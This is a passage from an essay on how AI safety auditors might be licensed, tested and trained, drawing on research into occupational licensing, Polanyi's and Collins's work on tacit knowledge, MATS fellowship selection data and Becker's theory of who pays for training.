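Economists have mostly found that licensing raises pay or prices, but have found much less evidence that it raises quality. In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013), Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger used a national survey of American workers and found that about 29 per cent needed a licence, and that these workers earned about 18 per cent more than similar workers without one. Government certification, which does not stop uncertified people from doing the work, had a much smaller effect on pay. The comparison cannot fully rule out that licensed workers were more able to begin with.

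Joshua Angrist and Jonathan Guryan's *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (2008) uses national surveys of teachers to compare states that introduced compulsory tests for new schoolteachers with states that did not. Pay rose where states required a test, but the teachers did not come from more selective colleges. College selectivity is an imperfect measure of teacher quality, since a graduate of a less selective college may teach very well. Still, Angrist and Guryan offer a plausible explanation, which is that a test takes time and money and may put off able graduates who have other careers to choose from.

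The quality of dentists' work can be measured more directly. In *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (2000), Kleiner and Robert Kudrle examined the dental records of 464 new US Air Force recruits from states with stricter or laxer licensing rules. Recruits from the stricter states did not have healthier teeth, although dentists there charged and earned more.

Accounting is the closest example to AI auditing. At different times, many states raised the education requirement for certified public accountants from about four years of university to five. In *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (2021), John Barrios found that fewer people then entered the profession, and that the change kept out strong candidates as well as weak ones. Accountants who qualified under the tougher rule did no better in their later careers.

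These studies share a limitation as evidence about AI. Every American state licenses dentists and accountants, so the studies of those occupations compare strict requirements with somewhat looser ones. They cannot show what happens when a state introduces requirements for the first time.

*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), by Mark Anderson and colleagues, comes closer to doing so. American states and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and many midwives before then had no formal training. The researchers compared how many women died from pregnancy or childbirth in places with and without a licensing law. Licensing reduced these deaths by about 7 per cent. In the mid-1920s, around 65 American women died for every 10,000 live births, so a reduction of that size would have saved four or five of them.

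### Whether inspections improved audits

Two studies that Raji and colleagues cite suggest that the PCAOB's inspections improved financial audits. In one, *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after Congress created the board. These firms had worse records than those that stayed, and the auditors who took over their clients were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business.

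Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) uses a natural experiment in which some foreign governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting local auditors, even those of companies listed on American stock exchanges. It compares these auditors with foreign auditors whom the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients appeared to manipulate profits less.

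Together, the two studies make a fairly good case for checking auditors' work after they have entered the profession. More warnings could mean that auditors became more cautious rather than more accurate, but the lower level of manipulation is harder to explain that way.

Raji and colleagues also cite a two-year randomised trial which suggests that who pays the auditor matters at least as much. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had been choosing and paying the firms that measured their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some of the factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The auditors had the same profession and qualifications as before, so a stricter licence would not have fixed the main problem.

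### Which of these cases safety auditing resembles

Licensing has the most to offer where the buyer cannot judge the work and other people suffer when it goes wrong.

| Occupation | Can the buyer judge the work? | Who bears most of the harm? | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolteachers | Fairly well, since the school can watch them for years | Pupils | Tests raised pay without clear gains in quality |
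| Dentists | Partly, over repeated visits | The patient | Stricter licensing raised prices but did not improve teeth |
| Midwives, 1900–1940 | Poorly, and often too late | Mother and child | Licensing reduced deaths among mothers |
| Financial auditors | Partly, but the buyer may want a lenient one | Investors and creditors | Longer education did not help; inspections probably did |
| AI safety auditors | Partly, but the buyer may want a lenient one | Users and the public | No comparable studies |

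Financial auditing is the closest match to AI safety assessment. In both fields, the company being examined usually selects and pays the examiner, while outsiders rely on the result and bear much of the loss if it is wrong. The evidence is therefore stronger for an oversight body that inspects audits and can withdraw an auditor's credentials than for long compulsory education.

Bad AI audits are harder to detect than bad financial audits. A bad financial audit often comes to light when the company corrects its accounts or collapses, and an inspector can compare the auditor's work with accounting rules developed over many decades. An AI auditor may miss a dangerous ability that nobody misuses for years, if ever, so inspectors would have to create their own evidence, for instance by planting faults for auditors to find.

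Safety auditing also resembles midwifery in 1900, because in most places anyone can still set up as an AI auditor, and a modest requirement might exclude the least competent. But by 1900 doctors knew that clean hands and instruments prevented many of the infections that killed new mothers, so a licensing board had something useful to teach and examine. AI auditing has a few rules of this kind, such as checking that a test environment has no open internet connection. An exam that covered only these basics might do some good, but it would do very little to identify who can recognise a deceptive model.

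### Who would write the rules

Critics of licensing expect established firms to write the rules in their own favour, as medieval guilds often did. The worry is reasonable in AI, where the companies have much of the expertise and a lot of money. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The endorsement alone is weak evidence of self-interest, because the law's audit requirement applies only to large developers and does not directly burden small competitors.

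An earlier version of California's AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company later can therefore still have a reason to be lenient.

The final law also treats licensed accountants differently from other auditors. Accountants who comply with their own profession's standards count as meeting the law's rules on independence and competence, and the state accountancy board investigates when someone accuses them of breaking the law. Accountants already face strict rules, including a duty to be competent in the work they take on, but an accountancy board is an odd choice to judge whether someone tested an AI model properly. Large accounting firms may also gain an advantage over small specialists. Homewood and colleagues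 list the four largest accounting firms among the possible reviewers of AI companies, alongside evaluation organisations such as METR.

Under SB 813, the working groups that help develop standards must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including competitors makes it difficult for one company to write rules that suit only itself, though the companies could still agree on rules that benefit all of them.

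Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for their overseer. It would have many sources of funding and clear rules on conflicts of interest, and a significant part of its board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controlled it. Lead auditors could not own shares in the companies they audit, and would have to wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm.

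The small number of experts makes some of these rules hard to apply. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into doubt when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. A firm whose clients all pay the same amount needs at least seven to stay below 15 per cent, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of client. They would also let recent employees of AI companies work on audits as subcontractors with narrow technical tasks. These compromises are sensible, but each brings the auditor a little closer to the industry.

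The PCAOB's own experience shows why rules about changing jobs matter. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board was about to inspect, which let KPMG's staff improve the paperwork beforehand. KPMG agreed in 2019 to pay a $50 million penalty. In the same case, regulators found that some KPMG auditors had cheated on internal training exams by sharing answers.

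*Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors with interests of their own, since they work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research that might apply for accreditation. It would be hard to leave them out, because few other people have done this kind of evaluation. But new professions often admit their founders without an exam, as Texas did with experienced software engineers when it had no software exam. An AI overseer could avoid this exemption by giving its first auditors temporary credentials and testing them within a few years on the same terms as everyone else.

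## Whether competence in safety work can be written down and tested

An overseer can test its first auditors only if someone can write a test that competent people pass and others fail. Supporters of certificates and licences think such a test can cover enough of the work to be worthwhile. Supporters of apprenticeship doubt it, because they think most of what matters in safety work is tacit.

### Knowing more than we can tell

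The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physician and chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." He could ride a bicycle, for instance, but could not say how he kept his balance. *Tacit knowledge* (2009) includes another of his examples, a trainee doctor learning to read X-rays. At first the trainee sees little more than ribs and blotches, and the radiologist's remarks about them make no sense. After some weeks of looking and listening, the trainee starts to see what the radiologist sees, though neither could write instructions that would let a stranger do the same.

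People can often test a skill that they cannot put into words, and Polanyi's claim is only about putting it into words. Anyone can check in ten seconds whether a child can ride a bicycle. An examiner can show a trainee 50 X-rays of patients whose diagnosis later became certain, and count the correct readings. The examiner doesn't need a theory of how experts read X-rays, but does need cases with known answers, which are harder to find in AI safety than in a hospital archive.

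The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, which people learn in different ways:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but have not, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or because it has not occurred to them that the learner needs to know. A learner can get it by asking questions and watching, and someone can then write it down.
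- Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. It takes practice, preferably with someone to correct mistakes.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, like the rules for using a language. People pick it up by spending time in the group.

Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, uses baking to illustrate collective tacit knowledge. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but deciding how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable depends on the standards of the people who will eat it. He thinks scientists can in principle explain relational and somatic knowledge, but he currently sees no way to explain collective knowledge. The three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the learner, who notices only that the instructions are not enough.

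The evaluator who senses that a model succeeded too quickly is probably relying mostly on relational knowledge, because somebody could work out what looked wrong and write it down. Somatic knowledge matters little to people who work at a screen. Collective knowledge matters more, because the field has unwritten standards for good evidence that a model is safe. A newcomer who doesn't know them can follow every written rule and still design a test that convinces nobody.

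Collins's favourite example of collective knowledge is the fluent use of language, but language models have now learned this from text, without living among people. Nobody has written down all the rules they follow. A very large number of examples may therefore replace some of the time that a learner would otherwise spend with experts.

### Copying a laser

Collins began by studying the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970 and that worked at a much higher pressure than earlier ones. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes his interviews at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The laser was not especially large or expensive, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Yet Collins found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports. The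 British laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and staff exchanges with a laboratory that had a working laser, and they often had to go back for more help after a failure.

Some of what physicists lacked when they built the laser from a circuit diagram was very simple. They would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, as Collins explained in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, but the lead from there to the electrode was then too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode.

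The experts were also wrong about some of what mattered. One successful laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group found this impossibly difficult. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins thought better cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000. An apprentice at the first laboratory might well have learned to machine electrodes with unnecessary precision, along with the skills that were needed.

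Personal contact did not help if the contact lacked experience. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, quoted on the web page *Collins*, Harry Collins added that no scientist succeeded by learning from a "middle man". This is a reason to be cautious about training programmes that expand by having recent graduates teach skills they have barely practised.

The study is good evidence that newcomers to a young technology need to talk to people who have made it work, but weaker evidence that nobody could have written the knowledge down. Many early articles existed mainly to establish who had got there first, and some physicists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, because the visitors were competitors. A later article included scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool, and one American laboratory was building a laser from it, though only after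 telephoning the authors to check the measurements. Collins later concluded that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational, meaning that it could have been made explicit but was not, for reasons such as secrecy. AI companies also compete and keep secrets, so some of what looks like deep expertise inside them may just be unpublished information.

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, found that working together also lets people judge one another. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals kept ringing for an extraordinarily long time, but nobody in the West could reproduce the measurements. In 1998 a Glasgow group and the Russians exchanged week-long visits, but neither visit produced the result. One Russian left behind a crystal that, according to his notebooks, was worse than he had said. But the Glasgow physicists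 had watched him predict which changes to the apparatus would help, and they continued to trust him. They got the result in June 1999, after he returned for another week.

This supports working with candidates before hiring them, and suggests that a week is sometimes enough. But the Glasgow group could see within hours whether each prediction was right, which would not be possible in a week spent discussing which research question to pursue.

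### Designing nuclear weapons

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would lose part of the ability to build such weapons, even if every document survived.

*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints a study based on interviews with designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines but still relied on judgement to decide which parts of a program's results to trust. Senior designers passed this judgement on to younger ones by working with them and reviewing their designs. The interviewees thought a new designer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to put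 everything into a secret textbook but failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

MacKenzie and Spinardi recognised that the designers had reasons to exaggerate. Some were fighting a ban on nuclear testing, and it helped their case to claim that experience could not be replaced. The history of the weapons provides a partial check on that claim. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet scientists who set out to copy it still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Livermore, founded in 1952, had access to Los Alamos's documents, but its first two bombs fizzled in 1953.

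But the Soviet Union spent much of those four years producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, and Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos's designs. Every other country's first test seems to have worked, generally with little personal contact with an earlier successful team. Capable physicists evidently learned much of what they needed from documents and trial and error.

Safety practitioners will probably learn less from trial and error than laser builders or bomb designers do, because they have fewer ways to discover their mistakes. A builder can see whether a laser fires, and Livermore's designers could see that one of their bombs had failed because the test tower was still standing. But an evaluator who misses a dangerous ability gets the same result as one who correctly finds that a model lacks it. Beginners therefore need someone to show them what they missed,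 or they need to practice on models in which someone has planted an ability for them to find.

### Learning by taking part

In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger described learning as a change in a person's place within a community. The newcomer starts with small but real tasks and gradually takes on full responsibility, a process they called "legitimate peripheral participation". Apprentice tailors in Liberia began by hemming and sewing on buttons, then learned to sew garments together, and only later cut the cloth, where a mistake was expensive. By then they had handled many finished garments and knew how the pieces should fit.

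Lave and Wenger thought that some apprenticeships fail. Some apprentice butchers in American supermarkets spent much of their time wrapping meat at a machine from which they could not see the experienced cutters at work, so they had little chance to learn despite having the job and the title. AI safety fellows who use only published models have similarly little chance to learn implementation. Their book describes cases and does not compare apprentices with people taught in other ways, so it is more useful for explaining how apprenticeship can work than for showing that it works best.

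An apprentice also learns more from watching a tailor work than from watching someone think. Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman proposed "cognitive apprenticeship" in 1989 to deal with this. The expert works through a problem aloud, including the guesses and dead ends. The learner then tries a similar problem with prompts, which the expert gradually withdraws. Afterwards, the learner explains their reasoning and compares it with the expert's. One of their examples came from the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld, who asked students to bring him problems he had never seen and tried to solve them in front of the class.

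A mentor in model evaluation could do the same with a log of a model breaking into a practice server. She might point out that this attempt took 40 seconds when the others took ten minutes, and explain that she therefore wants to know which files the model opened first. She would ask the trainee what looked odd in the next log, then let the trainee read the one after that without help. Hundreds of people could learn from a recording of the first session, but somebody would still have to comment on their own attempts to read logs.

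### Getting experts to explain themselves

Cognitive task analysis is a more systematic way to put expertise into words. Interviewers take several experts through particular cases, asking what they noticed, what else they considered, and what would have changed their minds. The interviewers then combine the answers into a detailed procedure and ask another expert to correct it. They use several experts because each leaves out a lot without realising it. When Richard Clark and colleagues (2012) had surgeons describe an emergency repair to an artery, the surgeons omitted, on average, about 70 per cent of the decisions.

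Surgical teachers have tested cognitive task analysis in controlled trials. George Velmahos and colleagues (2004) randomly divided 26 new surgical trainees into two groups to learn how to insert a tube into a large vein. One group took a course based on the analysis, and the other learned in the usual way, from more senior doctors on the wards. When the trainees later did the procedure on patients, those from the course averaged 12.6 on a checklist of correct steps, compared with 7.5 for the others, and needed about half as many attempts to find the vein. In a trial of a procedure for opening the windpipe, Maura Sullivan and colleagues (2007) found that trainees taught from such an analysis still did better than the other trainees six months later.

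The trials were small, and the first compared the course with ward teaching that may have involved much less instruction, so part of the benefit could have come from more teaching. A checklist may also favour people whose course covered the same steps, though this can't explain the smaller number of attempts. Still, the results challenge the case for apprenticeship, because these were manual skills in a profession famous for teaching by example, and the trainees did better once somebody had written down what the experts were doing.

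Whether the method would work as well in AI safety depends largely on how long the knowledge remains current. Surgeons have inserted tubes into veins in much the same way for decades, so a few months of interviews can produce a course that stays useful for years. Methods for evaluating AI agents may change before the course is ready. A quicker version would be to interview three evaluators for an afternoon each after something goes wrong and add what they say to the training material that week. It is unclear whom to interview about research taste, since experienced researchers disagree about which of their colleagues have it.

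### What MATS's records show

AI safety has some data of its own on whether tests predict performance. MATS (2026) is a set of 31 short analyses of how the fellowship selects people, dated 10 May 2026. It names no author, and MATS does not seem to have cited it in its publications. It is probably a working document, because it uses MATS's internal records and recommends changes to the next selection round. Notes left in it suggest that an AI model wrote at least part of it. It describes the summer 2026 round in the past tense ("ran"), although MATS scheduled that round for June to August. Some of the commentary also contradicts the tables. The tables are therefore more reliable than the conclusions, though no one outside MATS has checked them.

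The main finding concerns a standard programming test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with whether they were admitted, and fellows' scores with the ratings their mentors gave them. For admission, the paper uses AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. For mentor ratings, the paper uses correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, where zero means the score doesn't help predict the rating.

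| MATS round | Coding test and admission: AUC | Coding test and mentors' ratings: correlation | Variation in ratings explained by all application features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 (499 applicants) | −0.11 (57 fellows) | 8% (57 fellows) |
| 8 | 0.70 (894 applicants) | −0.18 (70 fellows) | 34% (67 fellows) |
| 9 | 0.78 (924 applicants) | 0.02 (71 fellows) | 26% (55 fellows) |

The coding test predicted fairly well who was admitted, but not whom mentors later thought well of. For rounds 7 and 8, the admission data are approximate because the records show who met the mentors' standard rather than who received an offer.

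The last column comes from MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which combines the coding test with education, experience and, from round 8, reviewers' scores for the applications. The commentary gives the share of variation explained as under 25 per cent, which is wrong for two of the three rounds. However, the table makes the features look more useful than they are, because even random numbers will explain some of the variation in so small a group. If the model for rounds 8 and 9 had nine features, as the list suggests, random numbers would explain about 14 per cent in round 8 and 17 per cent in round 9. The usual adjustment for this lowers the figures to about 23 per cent for round 8, 12 per cent for round 9 and nothing for round 7.

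In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, four scores from application reviewers explained 16 to 18 per cent of the variation in ratings, while counts of the skills a language model found in applicants' CVs explained 5 to 6 per cent. MATS's more elaborate automated scoring might do better than these counts, but MATS did not test it against the ratings in this analysis.

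References seem to predict performance less well than employers believe. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that in round 9, mentors rated fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation about 0.3 points higher on a ten-point scale. Having such a referee did not improve the prediction once the analysis accounted for reviewers' scores. However, the analysis recorded only where the referees worked, and a supporter of apprenticeship could fairly reply that what matters is what the referee wrote and whether the reader knew them.

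### A test of research taste

In the summer 2026 round, MATS also tried to test research taste directly. Applicants for experimental work evaluated an imaginary research direction involving "nanobots", and graders judged whether they exceeded, met or fell below expectations. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took the test. Mentors ranked 47 per cent of those who exceeded expectations as people they would like to work with, compared with 28 per cent of those who met expectations and 12 per cent of those who fell below them. The test predicted mentors' rankings with an AUC of 0.63, about the same as MATS's main selection score in the same group.

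The taste test seems to measure something fairly consistently. Its two parts correlate at 0.64, according to MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses*, and its results are almost unrelated to the main selection score. But MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding the test to that score improved the AUC by about 0.05 at most, which could be due to chance.

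Nobody yet knows whether the people who did well on the test do better research. The analysis predates any ratings for this round, so it can show only that mentors tended to choose applicants with good results. If the mentors saw the results before choosing, some of that agreement is circular. The 24 applicants whom graders marked as having cheated with AI tools scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the top group's 64.4. An unsupervised written test of research taste may therefore measure how well the candidate's AI model answers it.

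### Whether selection hides a relation

MATS's analyst concluded that the coding test does not predict performance and recommended giving it less weight. An obvious objection is that mentors rated only people who had been admitted, a problem statisticians call range restriction. If nearly all of them were good programmers, the remaining differences in programming skill might matter little, even though programming skill matters a lot among applicants in general.

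The standard correction needs the correlation among those admitted, r, and the ratio u of the spread of test scores (their standard deviation) among all applicants to the spread among those admitted. The estimated correlation among all applicants is then

R = ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

If the scores of all applicants are twice as spread out as those of fellows (u = 2), a correlation of 0.30 among fellows becomes 0.53. But 0.02 becomes only 0.04, and −0.11 and −0.18 become about −0.22 and −0.34. The correction moves correlations further from zero without changing their sign, so it can't turn a result near zero into evidence that the test works.

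Small samples leave some room for error. Combining the three rounds gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.23 to 0.05. With u = 2, even the upper limit rises only to about 0.1.

But the formula assumes that MATS selected people on the coding test alone, when it used several signals. Selecting on several signals can completely hide a real relation between coding scores and later performance. Suppose applicants score 0, 1 or 2 for coding and 0, 1 or 2 for research, with every combination equally common. Suppose also that their later performance equals the coding score plus twice the research score. Among all applicants, the correlation between coding score and performance is 0.45.

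Now suppose the programme admits everyone whose two scores add up to at least 3. Fellows who scored 1 for coding must have scored 2 for research, so their performance is 5. Fellows who scored 2 for coding scored either 1 or 2 for research, so their performance is 4 or 6, which also averages 5. The correlation between coding score and performance among fellows is therefore zero, because the weaker programmers got in only if they were strong at research. The standard correction leaves it at zero, although coding skill matters just as much as before.

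In round 8 of MATS, coding test scores correlated at −0.33 with mentors' ratings of both fellows' knowledge of AI safety and their commitment to its aims, but at only −0.08 with ratings of how well they carried out research. One would expect this pattern if MATS admitted some weaker programmers because they already knew a lot about AI safety. The negative correlations are therefore poor evidence that good programmers make bad fellows.

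An analyst can partly undo the effect by comparing people who are alike on the other signals. In the invented example, among fellows who scored 2 for research, those with better coding perform better. MATS's joint analysis of application features does roughly this, and the coding test's contribution was still small or negative. That makes a large hidden relation between coding skill and performance less likely, but the analysis could not account for anything mentors learned from interviews or trial tasks.

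### Whether the ratings measure performance

The mentors' ratings, the other half of the comparison, may be at fault. Mentors rate fellows on skill in their area, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. If these four qualities were unrelated, no single factor could explain much more than 25 per cent of the variation in the ratings. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found one "overall quality" factor that explained 60 to 69 per cent in each of four rounds. The analyst calls this a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow rates them higher on everything. Good fellows may also just be good at most things, and the ratings cannot distinguish the two explanations.

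Mentors' ratings of these fellows hardly agree with the grades reviewers give the research plan each fellow writes during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between the two of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three rounds. The reviewers' grades also had almost no relation to whether fellows later published anything. Either reviewers and mentors value different things, or at least one group's scores are mostly noise.

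Random noise in mentors' ratings would not explain why the coding test correlates so weakly with them. If half of the variation in ratings were noise, the true correlation would be about 1.4 times the observed one, or 0.03 instead of 0.02. Bias is a more serious worry, because mentors may prefer fellows who share their views or need little of their time, and no formula can correct for that.

Mentors may also be rating fellows relative to one another. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* includes a comment from someone at MATS that mentors' ratings have consistently risen, but the 2026 analysis found averages between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in every round from 6 to 9. If the ratings are relative, the average could stay level while the fellows improved, and the ratings would not show that a test was picking better people every year.

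For these reasons, it would help to compare the tests with something other than mentors' opinions. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* does this for 87 applicants who took a five-hour engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose fellows. The correlation with the result was 0.05 for MATS's main selection score and 0.15 for the coding test. With u = 2, the coding test's correlation would rise to about 0.28, which would make it modestly useful, but the sample is too small to rule out a correlation of zero.

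Evidence from other occupations is more favourable to tests. After arguing that earlier reviewers had overcorrected for range restriction, Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) reviewed decades of hiring research and estimated that tests of job knowledge correlate with job performance at about 0.40, and samples of the work itself at about 0.33. Those estimates come mostly from established jobs where people agree on what good work is, whereas safety research is a new field without that agreement.

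MATS's data therefore show only that, among people who have already passed several filters, a few more points on a general coding test do little to predict whom mentors will rate highly. MATS has good reason to stop using the test for fine distinctions. It would be a mistake to infer that fellows don't need to program, or that an exam could not separate competent from incompetent auditors in a much more varied group of candidates.

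### Which tests suit which work

A written exam suits knowledge with agreed answers, such as the law, statistics and the basic checks on a test environment. If supervised, it can set a minimum standard for people who sign audits. Passing would show that a candidate knew to check for an open internet connection, but not that she would remember to do so when busy.

Examiners can better assess skills such as reading logs, finding faults in a test, repairing a safeguard and explaining a risk to a legislator by watching someone do them. The examiner only has to prepare a task and recognise a good result, without putting the skill into words. An examiner could, for example, plant 20 faults in a set of evaluation logs and require candidates to find at least 14 to pass. If each fault is equally hard to spot, an evaluator who normally catches 80 per cent of faults would pass about 91 per cent of the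 time, and one who catches 60 per cent would pass about 25 per cent. With only 5 faults and a pass mark of 4, the weaker evaluator's chance of passing rises to 34 per cent and the stronger one's falls to 74 per cent.

Such tests cost more than multiple-choice questions, and examiners must keep replacing the faults as models change and former candidates tell others what to look for. To test implementation work, examiners would also need something close to an AI company's own code. But people with no mentor to vouch for them can still take a work-sample test, and a public overseer could use such a test on auditors without first settling how much of their skill is tacit.

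Research taste is much harder to examine, because it takes years to tell good choices from bad ones. Suppose 40 per cent of a good researcher's projects turn out to matter, compared with 20 per cent of a mediocre one's. Over ten projects, the good researcher has about an 83 per cent chance of at least three successes, but the mediocre one still has a 32 per cent chance. A mentor on a 12-week fellowship sees only one project, and helped to choose it.

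Mentors can judge a fellow's taste by listening to their reasons, without waiting for the results. But the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust only where experts have had a chance to learn from regular and reasonably clear feedback. Mentors seldom get much feedback on their early impressions of a fellow's taste. Working with someone for years is probably still the best way to judge their taste and whether they will report bad news their employer does not want to hear. A fellowship is usually too short for that.

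## Who pays for skills that a worker can take to a rival

Years of supervised work are expensive, and an employer who pays for them may lose the trainee to a competitor soon afterwards. Supporters of training inside AI companies expect the companies to pay anyway, because they need the staff. Sceptics expect each company to leave the training to others and then hire their trainees. Economists have argued about this for more than a century, mostly in relation to factories and workshops.

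### Becker's argument

In 1912 the British economist Arthur Pigou argued that firms would train too few people, because trained workers can take their skills elsewhere. Gary Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, agreed that firms in a competitive market would not pay for such training, but thought that the trainees would pay for it themselves.

Becker distinguished general training, which is useful at many firms, from specific training, which is worth more at the firm that provides it. A doctor who trains at one hospital can use most of what she learns at another. If the training raises the value of her later work by 200, and hospitals compete for doctors, others will offer her up to 200 more. The hospital that trained her must match those offers or lose her, so it gets nothing back either way. It will train her only if she bears the cost, usually by accepting low pay while she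 learns:

W = P − C

Here W is the trainee's wage, P is the value of what she could produce if she spent all her time working, and C is the full cost of the training, including the value of the work she and her teachers miss during it. If P is 300 and C is 100, she earns 200. She accepts this wage because she will get the whole 200 increase later.

On this view, poaching does no harm. Rivals can copy an unpatented invention for free, but to use a worker's skill they must hire her and pay what the skill is worth.

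Specific training, such as learning one hospital's record system, doesn't raise what a doctor can earn elsewhere, so she won't want to pay for it. The hospital doesn't want to pay the full cost either, because it loses what it spent if she quits. Becker expected the two to share the cost, and the hospital to pay her a little more afterwards than she could get elsewhere so that she would stay.

His example of an employer that did the opposite was the American military, which paid much of the cost of training pilots and mechanics and then paid them less than civilian employers did. It attracted plenty of trainees but lost many of them once they were skilled. Well over 90 per cent of the country's commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

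Becker's solution works only if trainees can afford low pay and trust the firm to teach them. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, doubt both. Many people can't borrow enough to live on while they train. A firm can also promise training, pay a trainee's wage and then give her ordinary work, because mentoring and advice are hard to specify in a contract. This is a problem in AI safety, where a mentor's attention is most of what a fellowship offers.

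### When firms pay anyway

Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke noticed that many firms do pay for general training. American temporary work agencies, for instance, taught computer and clerical skills to anyone who wanted them, without requiring them to stay. Their explanation is that wages often rise less than productivity does.

Suppose that training costs 100 and raises a worker's output by 200. If her pay also rises by 200, a firm that paid for the training gets nothing back. If her pay rises by only 60, the firm gains 140, before the cost of training, from each trained worker who stays. It breaks even if about 71 per cent of them stay. If 80 per cent stay, the average gain per trained worker is 112, so the firm trains, but if only 60 per cent stay, the average falls to 84 and it doesn't.

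The training is worth doing in either case, since it costs 100 and produces 200. At 60 per cent retention, the firm would receive 84 of that, the worker 60, and the firms that hire the leavers 56. The worker could make the training profitable for the firm by accepting 20 less in pay during it, which would leave the firm 4 ahead and her 40 ahead. Alternatively, if the firm raised pay by another 10 and this brought retention back to 80 per cent, its average gain would be 104, again more than the training cost.

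Underpaying workers is not enough to make a firm train them. A firm that makes a profit of 50 on every worker, skilled or unskilled, gains nothing by making them more skilled. The gap between output and pay has to widen as skill rises. Acemoglu and Pischke give several reasons why it might:

- Changing jobs is costly, so the worker and the firm bargain over the gains from training, and each gets a share.
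- Other employers can't see how much she has learned or how able she is, so they offer her less than she is worth.
- General skills may be worth more in combination with knowledge of the firm. Someone who knows what her division is trying to do can make better use of a piece of software.

*The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002) supports the third reason, because in its model employers pay for general training as a result of being able to give specific training. According to *Is wage compression a necessary condition for firm-financed general training?* (2004), firms may pay even when the relative wages of skilled and unskilled workers are not compressed, though compression makes them more willing.

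The second reason implies that certificates could discourage firms from paying for training. If a certificate shows rivals what a worker can do, they will offer her more, and the firm that trained her will keep less of the gain. In the example, if certification doubled her pay rise to 120, the firm would gain only 64 on average at 80 per cent retention and would stop paying. Acemoglu and Pischke accept that this could happen. But certification also helps trainees check that they are getting the training they were promised, so they may become more willing to pay for it themselves.

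American data fit their theory better than Becker's. Loewenstein and Spletzer found in a national survey of young people that employers often paid the direct costs of apparently general courses, including some at business schools and technical institutes. Training paid for by a previous employer also raised wages more than training paid for by the current one. This suggests that employers keep part of the gain until the worker leaves, although some of the pattern could arise because people tend to change jobs when they get an unusually good offer.

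### What apprentices cost German and Swiss firms

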